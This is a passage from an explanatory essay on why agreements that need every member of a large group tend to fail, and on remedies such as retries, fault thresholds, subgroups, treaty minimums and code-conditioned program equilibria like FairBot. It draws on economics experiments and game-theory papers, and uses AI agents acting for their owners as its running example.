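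Suppose each member values a good at 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the good costs 0.25 per member, half its average value. A member who values it at 0 will not pay anything. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the group produces the good if a particular member reports a value of 1, and *q*₀ the chance if that member reports 0. A member who values the good at 1 can report 0, pay nothing and still receive it with probability *q*₀. The group can therefore charge that member at most *q*₁ − *q*₀ on average for an honest report.

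Half the members are expected to have a value of 1, so the group can collect at most ½*n*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) on average. This covers the cost only if the members who want the good outnumber the others by at least a quarter of the group, averaged over the occasions when the group produces it. In a group of a hundred, that means an average of 62.5 against 37.5, and a split that large is rare when each member is equally likely to want the good or not.

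| Members | Chance that the good is worth its cost | Highest possible chance of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Less than one in a trillion |

No payment scheme can do better if participation is voluntary and members' payments must cover the cost on average. The same weakness is why revenue in Tabarrok's example grew only with the square root of the group's size.

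The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for every group. Outside money could cover the shortfall, or a government could tax members without their consent. The result also assumes that the cost grows as fast as the group does. If the good in the example cost 2.5 in total at any size, a hundred members could raise the money more easily than ten. And if the organiser knew that every member valued the good at more than 0.25, it could charge each of them 0.25 and nobody would have a reason to refuse.

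Correlated values can help too. Lehrer and Neeman describe a group in which either everyone gains 1 from a change or everyone loses 1. The group can go ahead if all its members report a gain, and nobody benefits from lying, however large the group is. This case might fit agents whose owners all use a service in the same way. But Lehrer and Neeman show that correlation among neighbours is not enough. Under their conditions, voluntary bargaining by an anonymous procedure still fails in large groups if a member's value reveals almost nothing about the group as a whole.

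### How many contributors a large group can find

A group that does not need everyone can still fail if it requires too large a share of its members. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study a project that gives every member a benefit *v* if at least *m* of the *n* members take part. The cost of taking part differs between members, and each knows only its own. Some costs are close to zero, and others are higher than *v*. As *n* grows, the chance of success tends to 1 if *m* grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), and to 0 if *m* grows faster.

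The exponent 2/3 comes from the chance that a member is pivotal. When about *m* members are expected to take part, the chance that exactly *m* − 1 others take part is roughly proportional to 1/√*m*. A member takes part only if its cost is below *v* times that chance, so the number of willing members is proportional to *n*/√*m*. This number can reach *m* only if *m* grows no faster than *n*^(2/3).

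A threshold growing at exactly that rate would be 22 members in a group of 100 (22 percent), 100 in a group of 1,000 (10 percent), and 10,000 in a group of a million (1 percent). The theorem concerns only the rate of growth, so the limit for a particular group also depends on its costs and benefits. But a contract that always required 95 percent would handle random crashes well and still fail in large groups whose members had private costs of this kind.

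An organisation can help even if it can neither force its members to act nor pay them. In what Battaglini and Palfrey call a volunteer-based organisation, members say whether they are willing to take part. If fewer than *m* volunteer, nobody acts and nobody loses anything. If *m* or more volunteer, the organisation picks *m* of them at random. Each of those picked knows that exactly *m* − 1 others will act and that the project would fail without all *m*, so none has a reason to drop out.

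Their example is a community event that needs three helpers out of ten people and is worth 0.5 to each of them. The costs of helping are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone decides independently by the same rule, nobody helps, because the chance of being the deciding third helper is always too small to justify the cost. With a volunteer-based organisation, everyone with a cost below about 0.26 volunteers, and the event takes place about half the time. If the event needed all ten people, it would take place only if every person's cost were below 0.5, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

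In very large groups the organisation is subject to the same *n*^(2/3) limit, but its chance of success declines slowly. Battaglini and Palfrey find that it can remain useful with thousands of members, when an unorganised group of that size would have no chance.

### The price of the last signature

Every required signer has a veto, and a signer that knows its signature is the last one missing can ask for money. In the ten-agent game, the nine others gain 2 each from the agreement and nothing without it, so they would pay up to 18 between them for the tenth signature. If a hundred agents each gain 2, the last signer could ask for up to 198, even though its own contribution is still one unit.

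An agent that cannot bind itself to such a demand is bluffing, because it would rather sign without a side payment than let the agreement fail. The Thursday text leaves little room for bluffing, since it has fixed wording and a deadline at which all the signatures count together. But an owner could program an agent to sign only for a side payment of 10 and show the others the code. If two of the ten agents were programmed this way, they would demand a total of 20 from the other eight, which together gain only 16, and the agreement would fail. If each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of making a demand that the others will not meet, the chance that no agent makes one is 60 percent with ten agents and 0.6 percent with a hundred.

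A refusal may be a bluff or may reflect a real loss, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Many landowners may have wells on a single oil field, and they can get more out of it by running it as one operation, which is called unitisation. People generally agreed that unitisation was efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent of those in Texas were still not fully unitised, according to figures collected by Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins and cited by Lehrer and Neeman. Lehrer and Neeman attribute such delays to the number of parties and to uncertainty about their costs and benefits. Some owners may also have been waiting for a better offer.

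Letting a vote bind everyone removes the individual veto. Bond and Eraslan (2005), in *Bargaining collectively*, give the example of bondholders who negotiate with a troubled company and must all accept the result of their vote. A majority can then accept an offer without paying off the last objector, but it can also impose a loss on the minority. Agents with no authority above them would first all have to agree to be bound by the vote.

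### Confidence in everyone else

Large groups can have trouble even when nobody has a private value or a demand. In a *minimum-effort game*, every member chooses a level of effort, and the result depends on the lowest level chosen. Oechssler groups it with the stag hunt as a game with several equilibria, some of which are better for everyone. Suppose an extra unit of effort lowers a member's own payoff by 1 but raises every member's payoff by 2 if they all make it. A member should then make it only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. A single partner has to be at least 50 percent likely to make the effort, while fifteen others acting independently each have to be more than 95 percent likely.

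John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the game in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16, the minimum effort quickly fell to the lowest possible level and stayed there, while most pairs that played together repeatedly reached the highest. The large groups failed because one cautious member was enough to waste the effort of the rest. Their members had nothing to gain from free-riding, since full effort by everyone was an equilibrium.

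A unanimity-conditioned commitment solves this problem if signing is free, but even a small fee brings it back as the group grows. With the fee of 0.04 described earlier and a gain of 2 for each agent, paying the deposit is worthwhile if there is at least a 2 percent chance that everyone else pays. In a group of ten, each of the other nine agents must then be about 65 percent likely to pay. In a group of a hundred, each of the other ninety-nine must be about 96 percent likely to pay.

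### Groups of four, eight and twelve

*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) reports a direct test of binding commitments with 308 students, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, eight or twelve. Each student had 10 points a round, and every point contributed returned 2.4 points to the group as a whole. In each round, students first said whether they were willing to commit all 10 points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were too, and voted on whether to go ahead. If they all voted yes, the commitment bound them and took one extra point from each; otherwise it bound nobody.

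The experiment therefore required unanimity only among the students who had said they were willing. The others stayed free to contribute nothing.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a binding commitment | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Everyone willing, when at least one student was | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval when everyone was willing | 61% | 86% | 60% |
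| Approval when at least 75% but not all were willing | 44% | 11% | 13% |

When everyone in the group was willing, group size made no clear difference to approval, but everyone was seldom willing in the larger groups. Commitments that left out a few students were approved much less often in larger groups than in smaller ones. In groups of every size, about 20 percent of the students who could vote on such commitments always voted against them, though these students almost always approved a commitment that covered everyone.

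When every member has a veto, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who will use it, even if the share of objectors stays the same. If one student in five objects, independently of the others, 59 percent of groups of four would contain at least one objector, as would 83 percent of groups of eight and 93 percent of groups of twelve. Among groups that faced such a vote, the actual shares were 42, 77 and 90 percent.

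The objectors gave up a good deal of money. If eleven of twelve students committed and the last contributed nothing, each of the eleven would get 21 points and the outsider 32, compared with 10 each if nobody contributed. Detemple and Kosfeld attribute the refusals to a dislike of this inequality. The vetoes also did little to bring in the remaining students. After such a veto, an unwilling student became willing in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four and 28 percent of the time in the larger groups. If three unwilling students each have an independent 28 percent chance of becoming willing, all three will do so in the same round about 2 percent of the time.

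Larger groups do not appear to have a smaller share of people who would cooperate if others did. In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2025) asked participants how much they would contribute in response to different contributions by the others. The share of conditional cooperators was the same across group sizes, and they correctly expected others to be more cooperative in larger groups.

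### Why a conditional mechanism could work with fifteen

Casari, Ordaz-Cuevas and Tavoni found in 2025 that a conditional contribution mechanism worked in groups as large as 15, according to Oechssler. Casari lists that experiment among those in which conditional strategies similar to the ones countries use at climate conferences substantially raised cooperation.

In Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, a student could say she was willing, see that someone else was not, and then block the commitment for all the others. Under a conditional mechanism that selects the largest consistent group, someone who insists on full participation drops out without stopping others who have set lower conditions. Suppose that in a group of twelve, one member refuses to contribute, two will contribute only if all eleven others do, and nine will contribute if at least eight others do. The nine then contribute,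 whereas under Detemple and Kosfeld's rule the two would have stopped them.

This advantage disappears if each of the twelve members requires all eleven others to commit. Repetition may matter too, since members of a conditional mechanism can adjust their conditions from round to round. Detemple and Kosfeld's students also had 20 rounds, but they could only commit everything or nothing.

The payoffs may explain part of the difference. Because Detemple and Kosfeld held the group's total return on a contributed point at 2.4, each member's return fell from 0.6 in groups of four to 0.2 in groups of twelve. Weimann and Brosig-Koch find that small changes in this individual return strongly affect contributions in large groups. In Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, a commitment by a given share of the group was equally profitable at every size, but contributions outside a binding commitment still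 fell as groups grew. An experiment would have to run both procedures in groups of twelve or fifteen with the same returns to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the payoffs.

A unanimous vote can also raise contributions, as Feige and colleagues found with a vote that bound the whole group and so left no outsiders for members to resent.

### Second attempts and tolerance for faults

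Retrying is the easiest remedy for accidental failures, if the group keeps the signatures it already has. At an error rate of 1 percent, letting the agents that failed try once more lowers each agent's overall failure rate to 0.01 percent. A group of a hundred then reaches unanimity 99 percent of the time, and a group of a thousand 90 percent. If everyone had to start again after each failure, a hundred agents would need about three attempts on average and a thousand agents about 23,000. Neither method helps with an agent that always fails or declines to sign. The students in the groups of twelve had 20 attempts and rarely succeeded.

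A group can also tolerate one fault by requiring nine signatures instead of ten. If each agent has a 1 percent error rate, this raises the chance of success from 90 to 99.6 percent. But an agent that expects the others to sign now does better by refusing, because its signature is rarely needed. It gets about 2.47 on average if it refuses, compared with 1.97 if it signs.

At a higher error rate, allowing one missing signature no longer encourages agents to withhold theirs on purpose. An agent gains 1.7 by signing when exactly eight of the other nine have signed, and loses 0.7 by signing when all nine have. Once each agent fails more than about 4.4 percent of the time, the first case is common enough to make signing the better choice. At an error rate of 5 percent, requiring nine signatures instead of ten raises the chance of success from 60 to 91 percent, and no agent gains by deliberately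 withholding its signature. The group should therefore allow no more missing signatures than the number of faults it expects. If it can tell a crash from a refusal, it can excuse only crashes and avoid this trade-off.

Asking for less from each member may not be enough to win over reluctant ones. Detemple and Kosfeld cite a 2014 experiment by Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues in which groups of ten that could choose a minimum contribution for their members did no better than groups that had to commit to full contributions.

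### Splitting the group

The ten agents could instead sign two separate agreements, each among five of them. If all five members of one group contribute, each gains 0.5 from that group's contributions alone, so they have a reason to sign whatever the other five do. A refusal cancels five contributions instead of ten. At an error rate of 5 percent, the average total gain rises from 12.0 with one agreement to 15.5 with two. But an agent that refuses loses only 0.5 instead of 2, so a modest side offer could tempt it away.

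Subgroups work here because each contributed unit returns 0.3 to every agent, so any four contributors get back more than they put in. If the total return per unit stays at 3 while the group grows, the return to each agent shrinks, and a subgroup has to include more than a third of all the agents to be worth joining. A hundred agents would need subgroups of at least 34. At an error rate of 1 percent, two groups of fifty would each reach unanimity 61 percent of the time, which is better than the 37 percent for a single group of a hundred but still far from reliable.

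Subgroups can also use up their gains making members comply. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a climate club modelled on a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members cut emissions and penalise countries that stay outside. The club increased cooperation compared with voluntary contributions but did not increase participants' total surplus.

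## Whether the group would really call cooperation off

Lower thresholds protect a group against accidents but give its members a reason to go missing on purpose. On paper the Thursday text avoids the problem, because after a refusal the nine signers have to keep their units. An old objection is that they would not actually do so:

1. If nine agents sign and one refuses, each of the nine nets 1.7 by contributing along with the other eight, and 0 by calling everything off.
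2. Nothing stops the nine from signing a new agreement among themselves.
3. They will therefore sign one.
4. The tenth agent foresees this, compares the 2.7 it gets by refusing with the 2 it gets by signing, and refuses.

No agent in the group would block the new agreement. Even the refuser would consent, because it gets 2.7 with the agreement and 0 without it. A rule that all ten agents must approve any amendment would therefore not protect the original text. Holding the other nine to that text would require an outside party that insists on it or a device that the agents cannot bypass.

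### Four contributors instead of ten

If the tenth agent can refuse and free-ride on the other nine, then the ninth can do the same to the remaining eight. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, turn this into a general challenge to the Coase Theorem, which holds that voluntary agreements lead to efficient outcomes if enforcing them costs nothing. They argue that agents must also be free to stay out of the bargaining. In their model, each agent first decides independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain efficiently among themselves.

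Of the ten agents, those that participate will agree to contribute if there are at least four of them, the smallest group that benefits from contributing. Each agent knows this, so it can work out what happens if it leaves.

| Agents taking part | Each nets by staying | An agent that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

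Agents gain by leaving until only four remain. Each of the four then stays because cooperation would end without it, while an outsider that joined them would cut its own gain from 1.2 to 0.5. The total gain is 8 instead of 20, even though the four bargained perfectly well. Nobody taking part is also an equilibrium, because one agent alone achieves nothing.

Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, use the same linear game to analyse treaties and point out that treaties achieve least when there is most to gain. If each unit returned 0.15 to every agent, seven agents would have to take part before contributing left them better off, and the group would get 70 percent of the possible gain. The group would get 40 percent at a return of 0.3, and 20 percent at 0.6, where two agents are enough.

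### When every agent might be one of the four

Identical agents have no way to settle which four take part, just as they could not settle which eight should pledge to Tabarrok's contract. Dixit and Olson therefore also consider *mixed* equilibria, in which each agent takes part with the same probability, set so that taking part and staying away are equally good. An agent gains 0.2 by taking part if exactly three of the other nine do, and loses 0.7 if four or more of them do, so the condition is

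0.2 × Pr(exactly 3 of the other 9 take part) = 0.7 × Pr(4 or more of them take part).

The only nonzero solution is a probability of about 14 percent. At that probability, four or more agents turn up in about 4 percent of attempts, and the expected total gain is 0.33.

Random participation does better than the equilibrium without randomising when an agent gets back nearly as much as it contributes. At a return of 0.9 per unit, each agent takes part about 34 percent of the time, and the group expects to gain about 27 out of a possible 80. Without randomising, exactly two agents take part and the group gains 16. But Hong and Karp find that random participation leads to worse results for most costs.

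Dixit and Olson's model also has a fully efficient equilibrium, but even very small transaction costs eliminate it. The ten agents show how this can happen. Suppose that whenever someone is absent, the others adjourn and call a new meeting, which they expect everyone to attend. If meetings are free and immediate, nine agents prefer to adjourn, because they get 2 each next time instead of 1.7 now. An agent then gains nothing by staying away, so all ten attend. But if another meeting costs each agent more than 0.3, the nine will go ahead without the tenth. In a group of a thousand with the same total return of 3 per unit, 999 agents get 1.997 each without the last one, so a cost of just over 0.003 each is enough to make them go ahead.

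Small attendance costs also eliminate the random equilibrium. With ten agents, if attending costs an agent more than about 0.003, it isn't worthwhile at any shared probability of attendance, and no agent attends.

### Ruling out a second agreement

One reply is to prevent the nine agents from replacing the agreement. A smart contract that nobody can amend only partly does this, because once it returns the nine units, as the text requires, the nine agents can put them into a new contract that leaves out the refuser.

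The first contract therefore has to make the second unprofitable. For example, each signer could post a deposit that it forfeits if it contributes after the agreement has failed. The deposit must exceed 1.7, the value of contributing with eight others, which is more than twice the 0.7 needed to make signers keep their word. If the refuser can offer side payments, it could give each signer 0.3 from its 2.7, and the deposit would have to be at least 2. Whoever holds the deposits must also refuse to return them, even if all ten agents ask.

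Dixit and Olson's own remedy is a form of coercion. That restores efficiency, but participation is then no longer voluntary in their sense.

### Further chances to join

The nine may also prefer to wait, even if nothing binds them to, when the refuser can still join later. In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), countries can negotiate in every period until some of them sign a permanent agreement. Suppose the ten agents play this game and all expect a full agreement next period. Each of the nine gets 1.7 in every period if they sign now, or nothing this period and 2 in every later one if they wait.

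Let δ be the value an agent places on a payoff next period, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The nine agents do better to wait if 2δ is greater than 1.7, that is, if δ is above 0.85. Refusing then achieves only a period of delay, so a would-be refuser signs at once. The threat is credible because the nine agents serve their own interests by carrying it out.

Expectations can settle on a smaller group in the same way. Suppose everyone expects five particular agents to sign, and δ is above 0.4. If one of the five holds back, the other four will wait for it. The five agents outside the group free-ride permanently. Kováč and Schmidt also study a version in which a lottery decides each period who should join. With ten agents, the lottery makes small agreements harder to sign. Nine agents that sign today get 1.7 each, but each could expect 1.8 from a new draw, because it would have a one-in-ten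 chance of becoming the free rider. If δ is above about 0.944, no group smaller than ten ever signs.

Software agents can meet again within seconds, so they often lose little by waiting. But larger groups need more patience. With a hundred agents and the same total return of 3 per unit, 99 of them could net 1.97 each by going ahead without the last one, so δ has to be above 0.985 for them to wait.

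*Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) lets agents pay one another and bring in a refuser after the others have signed. In one example, three players each hold one unit, and each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every player. If all three contribute, each nets 0.8. If one stays out, the two contributors net 0.2 each and the refuser nets 1.2. The three can then agree that the refuser will contribute too, and split the extra 0.8 in total payoff equally. That leaves the contributors with about 0.47 each and the refuser with about 1.47, so refusing looks profitable.

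But the two contributors can anticipate this. They would do better to sign nothing and start again with all three as equals, which would give each of them 0.8. Okada proves that if the chance of talks breaking down permanently between rounds is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately. He sets aside the trivial equilibrium in which nobody ever takes part.

The same argument is less secure for the ten agents, because nine of them are more willing to go ahead without a refuser if they might win it over later. If the nine sign first and then pay the tenth to join, splitting the extra gain of 2 equally among all ten, each of the nine ends up with 1.9, close to the 2 it would get by starting again. If talks collapse, each keeps 1.7 if the nine have already signed, but gets 0 if they have not. The nine therefore hold out only if the chance of collapse is below about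 5.6 percent.

Participation also depends on how the parties divide the gains from later talks. *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities* (Hirai and Shinohara, 2024) models participants who first produce a public good and then negotiate with the non-participants over how much more to provide. More players, and in some cases all of them, take part from the start if participants have strong bargaining power in the second round.

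### Setting the minimum in advance

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports that almost all international environmental treaties set a minimum level of participation. The Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 percent of 1990 greenhouse gas emissions. A convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties.

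McEvoy and colleagues model groups that vote on the minimum before anyone decides whether to join. Suppose the ten agents vote for a minimum of *s* and exactly *s* of them later join. An agent nets 0.3*s* if it stays out and 0.3*s* − 1 if it joins. If it thinks it is as likely to join as any other agent, it expects to net 0.2*s* on average. This is highest when *s* is 10, so every agent votes for unanimity.

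Even an agent that plans to stay out wants a high minimum. It gets 1.2 if four others contribute and 2.7 if nine do, so it would vote for nine. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model such rules to explain why countries often accept a minimum unanimously even though some do not intend to sign.

McEvoy and colleagues had groups in the laboratory vote on a minimum coalition size. When the best outcome required everyone to contribute, coalitions usually formed, and most included everyone. When contributions from half the group were enough, a coalition of that efficient size formed in only 23 percent of trials. Everyone joined in another 18 percent, although the extra contributions were wasted. Even when a group had voted for the efficient minimum, a coalition of that size formed only about half the time.

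The researchers attribute this to people who dislike earning less than free riders. In their model, a coalition member's satisfaction falls as the average amount by which others out-earn it rises. Suppose each of the ten agents weighs that average gap as heavily as its own payoff. With five contributors, a member nets 0.5, but the five outsiders are each one unit ahead, which averages 0.56 across the other nine agents, so the member would rather call the agreement off. With six contributors, it nets 0.8 and the gap is 0.44, so it goes ahead. The smallest group that can form therefore rises from four to six, and the total gain from 8 to 12.

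A minimum is still a promise not to go ahead with fewer members, so the credibility objection applies to it too. Hong and Karp note that a minimum set in advance may commit an agreement's members to act against their own interests once they know how many have joined. In *The strategic nonparticipation and strategic delegation*, a KAKEN report on a Japanese research project, the economist Ryusuke Shinohara finds that a minimum does not increase participation if countries can renegotiate after missing it. In Okada's model, by contrast, renegotiation helps because participants have a reason to start again if they expect the refuser to return. If the refuser expects them to settle for a smaller agreement instead, the minimum gives it no reason to join.

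### Shutting out the refuser

If the group can deny the benefit to non-members, as with Tabarrok's bridge, the nine don't need to threaten to call off cooperation. This works for a service that can refuse requests from agents that haven't signed, but the group must also be willing to keep them out. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) show in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* that a group may undo its own exclusion if it can sell access later.

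In their example, two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Their combined gain is largest with the high-quality cable, which leaves each family with 8 if they split the gain equally.

Suppose family A refuses to contribute. Family B can buy a cable alone and keep A off it, but once it has, it gains by selling A access. If they bargain on equal terms, A pays half of what access is worth to it. The better cable would leave B with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4, and the cheaper one with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5. So B buys the cheaper cable, and A gets 10, more than the 8 it would have got by contributing. The total falls from 16 to 15. If A expects B to refuse, A does better to buy the cable itself, so each family wants the other to buy first.

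Ellingsen and Paltseva acknowledge that the example relies on the debatable assumption that a family staying out of the first negotiation can ignore all offers but cannot make its own. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, which presents a later model of contracting, they find that two players always reach an efficient outcome under an equilibrium concept they call consistent. But with more than two players and voluntary participation, there are situations in which every such equilibrium is inefficient.

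They find that free-riding on other players' agreements can be avoided if individuals do not own all their actions, which may mean owning assets collectively. Agents that share a rate-limited service could own the right to send requests as a group, so that an agent outside the agreement could not send any. Someone would still have to set up that ownership before the agents decide whether to take part.

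### What people do when someone stays out

Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*. Outcomes were not fully efficient, as the theory predicts, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than predicted, particularly with larger numbers of players. Because each group is compared with the theory's prediction for it, larger groups did not necessarily cooperate more than smaller ones. In Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, which used a similar procedure, larger groups cooperated much less than smaller ones.

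Letting participants talk beforehand did little to help them form the efficient coalition. Kalai and colleagues' optimism about talk applies to players that all want to sign the same contract, but here each player would rather stay out while the others sign.

One reason the theory is too pessimistic may be that people really do call cooperation off. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) cites a 2009 experiment in which Michael Kosfeld and colleagues studied groups of four. Participants were reluctant to set up an institution that left someone out, and about 75 percent of the successful institutions included everyone. If members had cared only about money, the smallest profitable group would have gone ahead.

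A dislike of free riders can thus stop a group from cooperating without everyone, as a binding clause would, though it lowered the payoffs of the objectors in Detemple and Kosfeld's study. An AI agent that only maximises its owner's payoff would have no such dislike and would go ahead with nine members. Its owner would have to program it to refuse and convince the other agents that it will not be reprogrammed.

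### Simulated populations

Evolutionary models don't depend on what rational agents would do after a refusal, because each simulated player follows a fixed strategy. Strategies spread when players copy more successful neighbours. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, placed 10,000 players on a grid to play public goods games in groups of five. Each strategy specified whether to commit, whether to contribute if enough members committed, and whether to contribute if too few did.

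Without fines or rewards, only a threshold of three led to more cooperation than a game without commitments. Only players that never committed survived at lower thresholds, while at higher thresholds all the survivors made commitments but many didn't keep them.

Fining players that broke a commitment made high thresholds the most effective. At thresholds of four and five, most defectors had committed and so were fined, whereas at low thresholds defectors avoided the fine by never committing. When fines were small, intermediate thresholds were better at sustaining some cooperation in games with low returns. Rewarding players that kept their commitments produced a lot of cooperation at every threshold.

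With a threshold of five and fines, some cooperation survived even when a contributed unit returned no more than 1.1 units to the whole group. Three strategies replaced one another in a cycle. Cheats, who committed and then broke their word, displaced honest players. Defectors who never committed then displaced the cheats, because only the cheats paid fines. Honest players displaced those defectors because they gained in groups of honest players. All three strategies defected whenever the commitment failed to form.

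Calling cooperation off can therefore persist in a population whose members do it automatically. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) assume the same behaviour in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, where firms that propose a joint plan for adopting new technology go back to their own preferred choice if any member refuses. Players in both models cannot draw up a second agreement after the first one fails, so the simulations do not test whether a group that could renegotiate would carry out its threat.

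### The cost of a threat that works

A group that has ruled out every smaller agreement loses all the gains from cooperation when a member misses the deadline by accident. At the 5 percent error rate considered earlier, the ten agents gain 12.0 on average. They would average 19.0 if all ten tried to sign and those that succeeded could always go ahead. But when agents can go ahead without the full group, only four contribute in Dixit and Olson's game, for a total gain of at most 8. If each of those four fails to sign at the same rate and all four signatures are needed, the agreement that requires all ten still does better on average unless the failure rate is above about 14 percent.

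A less wasteful rule would let the same ten agents try again after a failure but never let nine go ahead without the tenth, so an agent that refused on purpose would only cause a delay. An agent that had shut down permanently would still block the other nine. They could let a neutral party remove it from the list, but then an agent that faked its own shutdown would collect 2.7 as a free rider.

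## Conditioning on another agent's code

Every device so far relies on something outside the agents, such as a court, a deposit fund or a neutral party, to enforce what they signed. Programs that can read one another's code may not need outside enforcement. If the tenth agent's owner can see from the code that the other nine programs will keep their units whenever the tenth does, the threat to call off cooperation is credible, provided that the programs shown are the ones that will run.

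In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the text of all the others and then acts. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) reports that Tennenholtz proved such equilibria can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs. This is much the same range as Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices can reach.

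### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it. A version for the ten agents looks like this:

```
input: the source code of all ten programs
if all ten are identical to this program's own code:
    contribute the unit
otherwise:
    keep the unit
```

Suppose all ten owners submit this program. Each copy finds ten identical texts and contributes, so each agent gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the nine copies detect the difference and keep their units. The different program gets 0 if it keeps its unit and −0.7 if it contributes, so no owner gains by switching. Owners who switch together cannot all gain either, for the same reason as with signatures.

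The programs cannot draw up a second agreement after a refusal, but their owners might. The proof assumes that all ten owners submit only once, at the same time. If one owner could first publish a program that always keeps its unit, the other nine would do best to submit a version for nine members, and Dixit and Olson's objection would apply again.

The comparison also covers every character. If one vendor adds a comment to its copy, all ten programs detect a mismatch and the group loses its whole gain of 20, although the comment doesn't change what the program does. A faithful translation into another programming language also fails. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the two-player program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. In pairwise games, each vendor's programs would still cooperate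 among themselves, but in the ten-agent version, six programs from one vendor and four from another all contribute nothing, though either group would gain by contributing alone.

Owners can avoid this by all downloading the same file, which then serves as the text of their contract. They could also give each program a list of other acceptable programs. But somebody has to check every entry in advance, and the lists go out of date whenever a vendor releases an update.

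### Cooperating on finding a proof

A more robust program responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a mathematical proof, based on the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

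Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Their conditions seem circular, like those of two people who each say "I will if you will", because what each can prove about the other depends on what the other can prove about it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 percent guessed that the two programs would find no proof and defect.

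The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C itself. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The code shows that if C has a proof, C is true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate.
2. A standard technique in logic yields a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then C is true".
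3. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Together with S, this gives a proof of C, and by step 1, C is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if S has a proof, then C is true. That is exactly what S means, so S now has a proof.
5. By step 3, C has a proof too. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The formal system can express each of these steps, so together they form a proof that the programs can find. The outcome depends on which action a proof triggers. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program with enough room to search both defect, even though its rule sounds friendlier. The argument is the same, with the actions exchanged.

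Barasz and colleagues prove that two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. The programs can be in different languages and use different formal systems, provided that the formal systems share a suitable common core. The proof extends to ten agents if each program contributes when it finds a proof that the other nine will. If there is a proof that all ten contribute, each program finds it and contributes, so Löb's theorem applies as it does with two agents. An agent that switches to keeping its unit gets 0, because there is no proof that it will contribute and so the other nine keep theirs.

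Each program can also have its own threshold *t* and contribute if it can prove that at least *t* others will. The programs that contribute are then the largest consistent group, the one that Heitzig's activation rule selects. If the statement "everyone in this group contributes" has a proof, each member can derive that enough others contribute, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore has a proof. Nobody outside the group contributes, because all contributors must have their conditions met and so belong to a consistent group. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, agents that joined one at a time stopped after the first, whereas programs that search for proofs would all contribute, without a central program to count commitments.

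### How long the proofs have to be

FairBot's search has no length limit, so it might never end. A practical version stops after checking all proofs of up to *k* characters. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, which implies that two of them cooperate once *k* is large enough. How large *k* must be is an open question, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians for an explicit threshold, which designers could use to set the search limit.

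Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that both programs finish in a fraction of a second if the search starts with the right proof. Ten owners could therefore circulate a proof with their programs, and each program would only have to check it.

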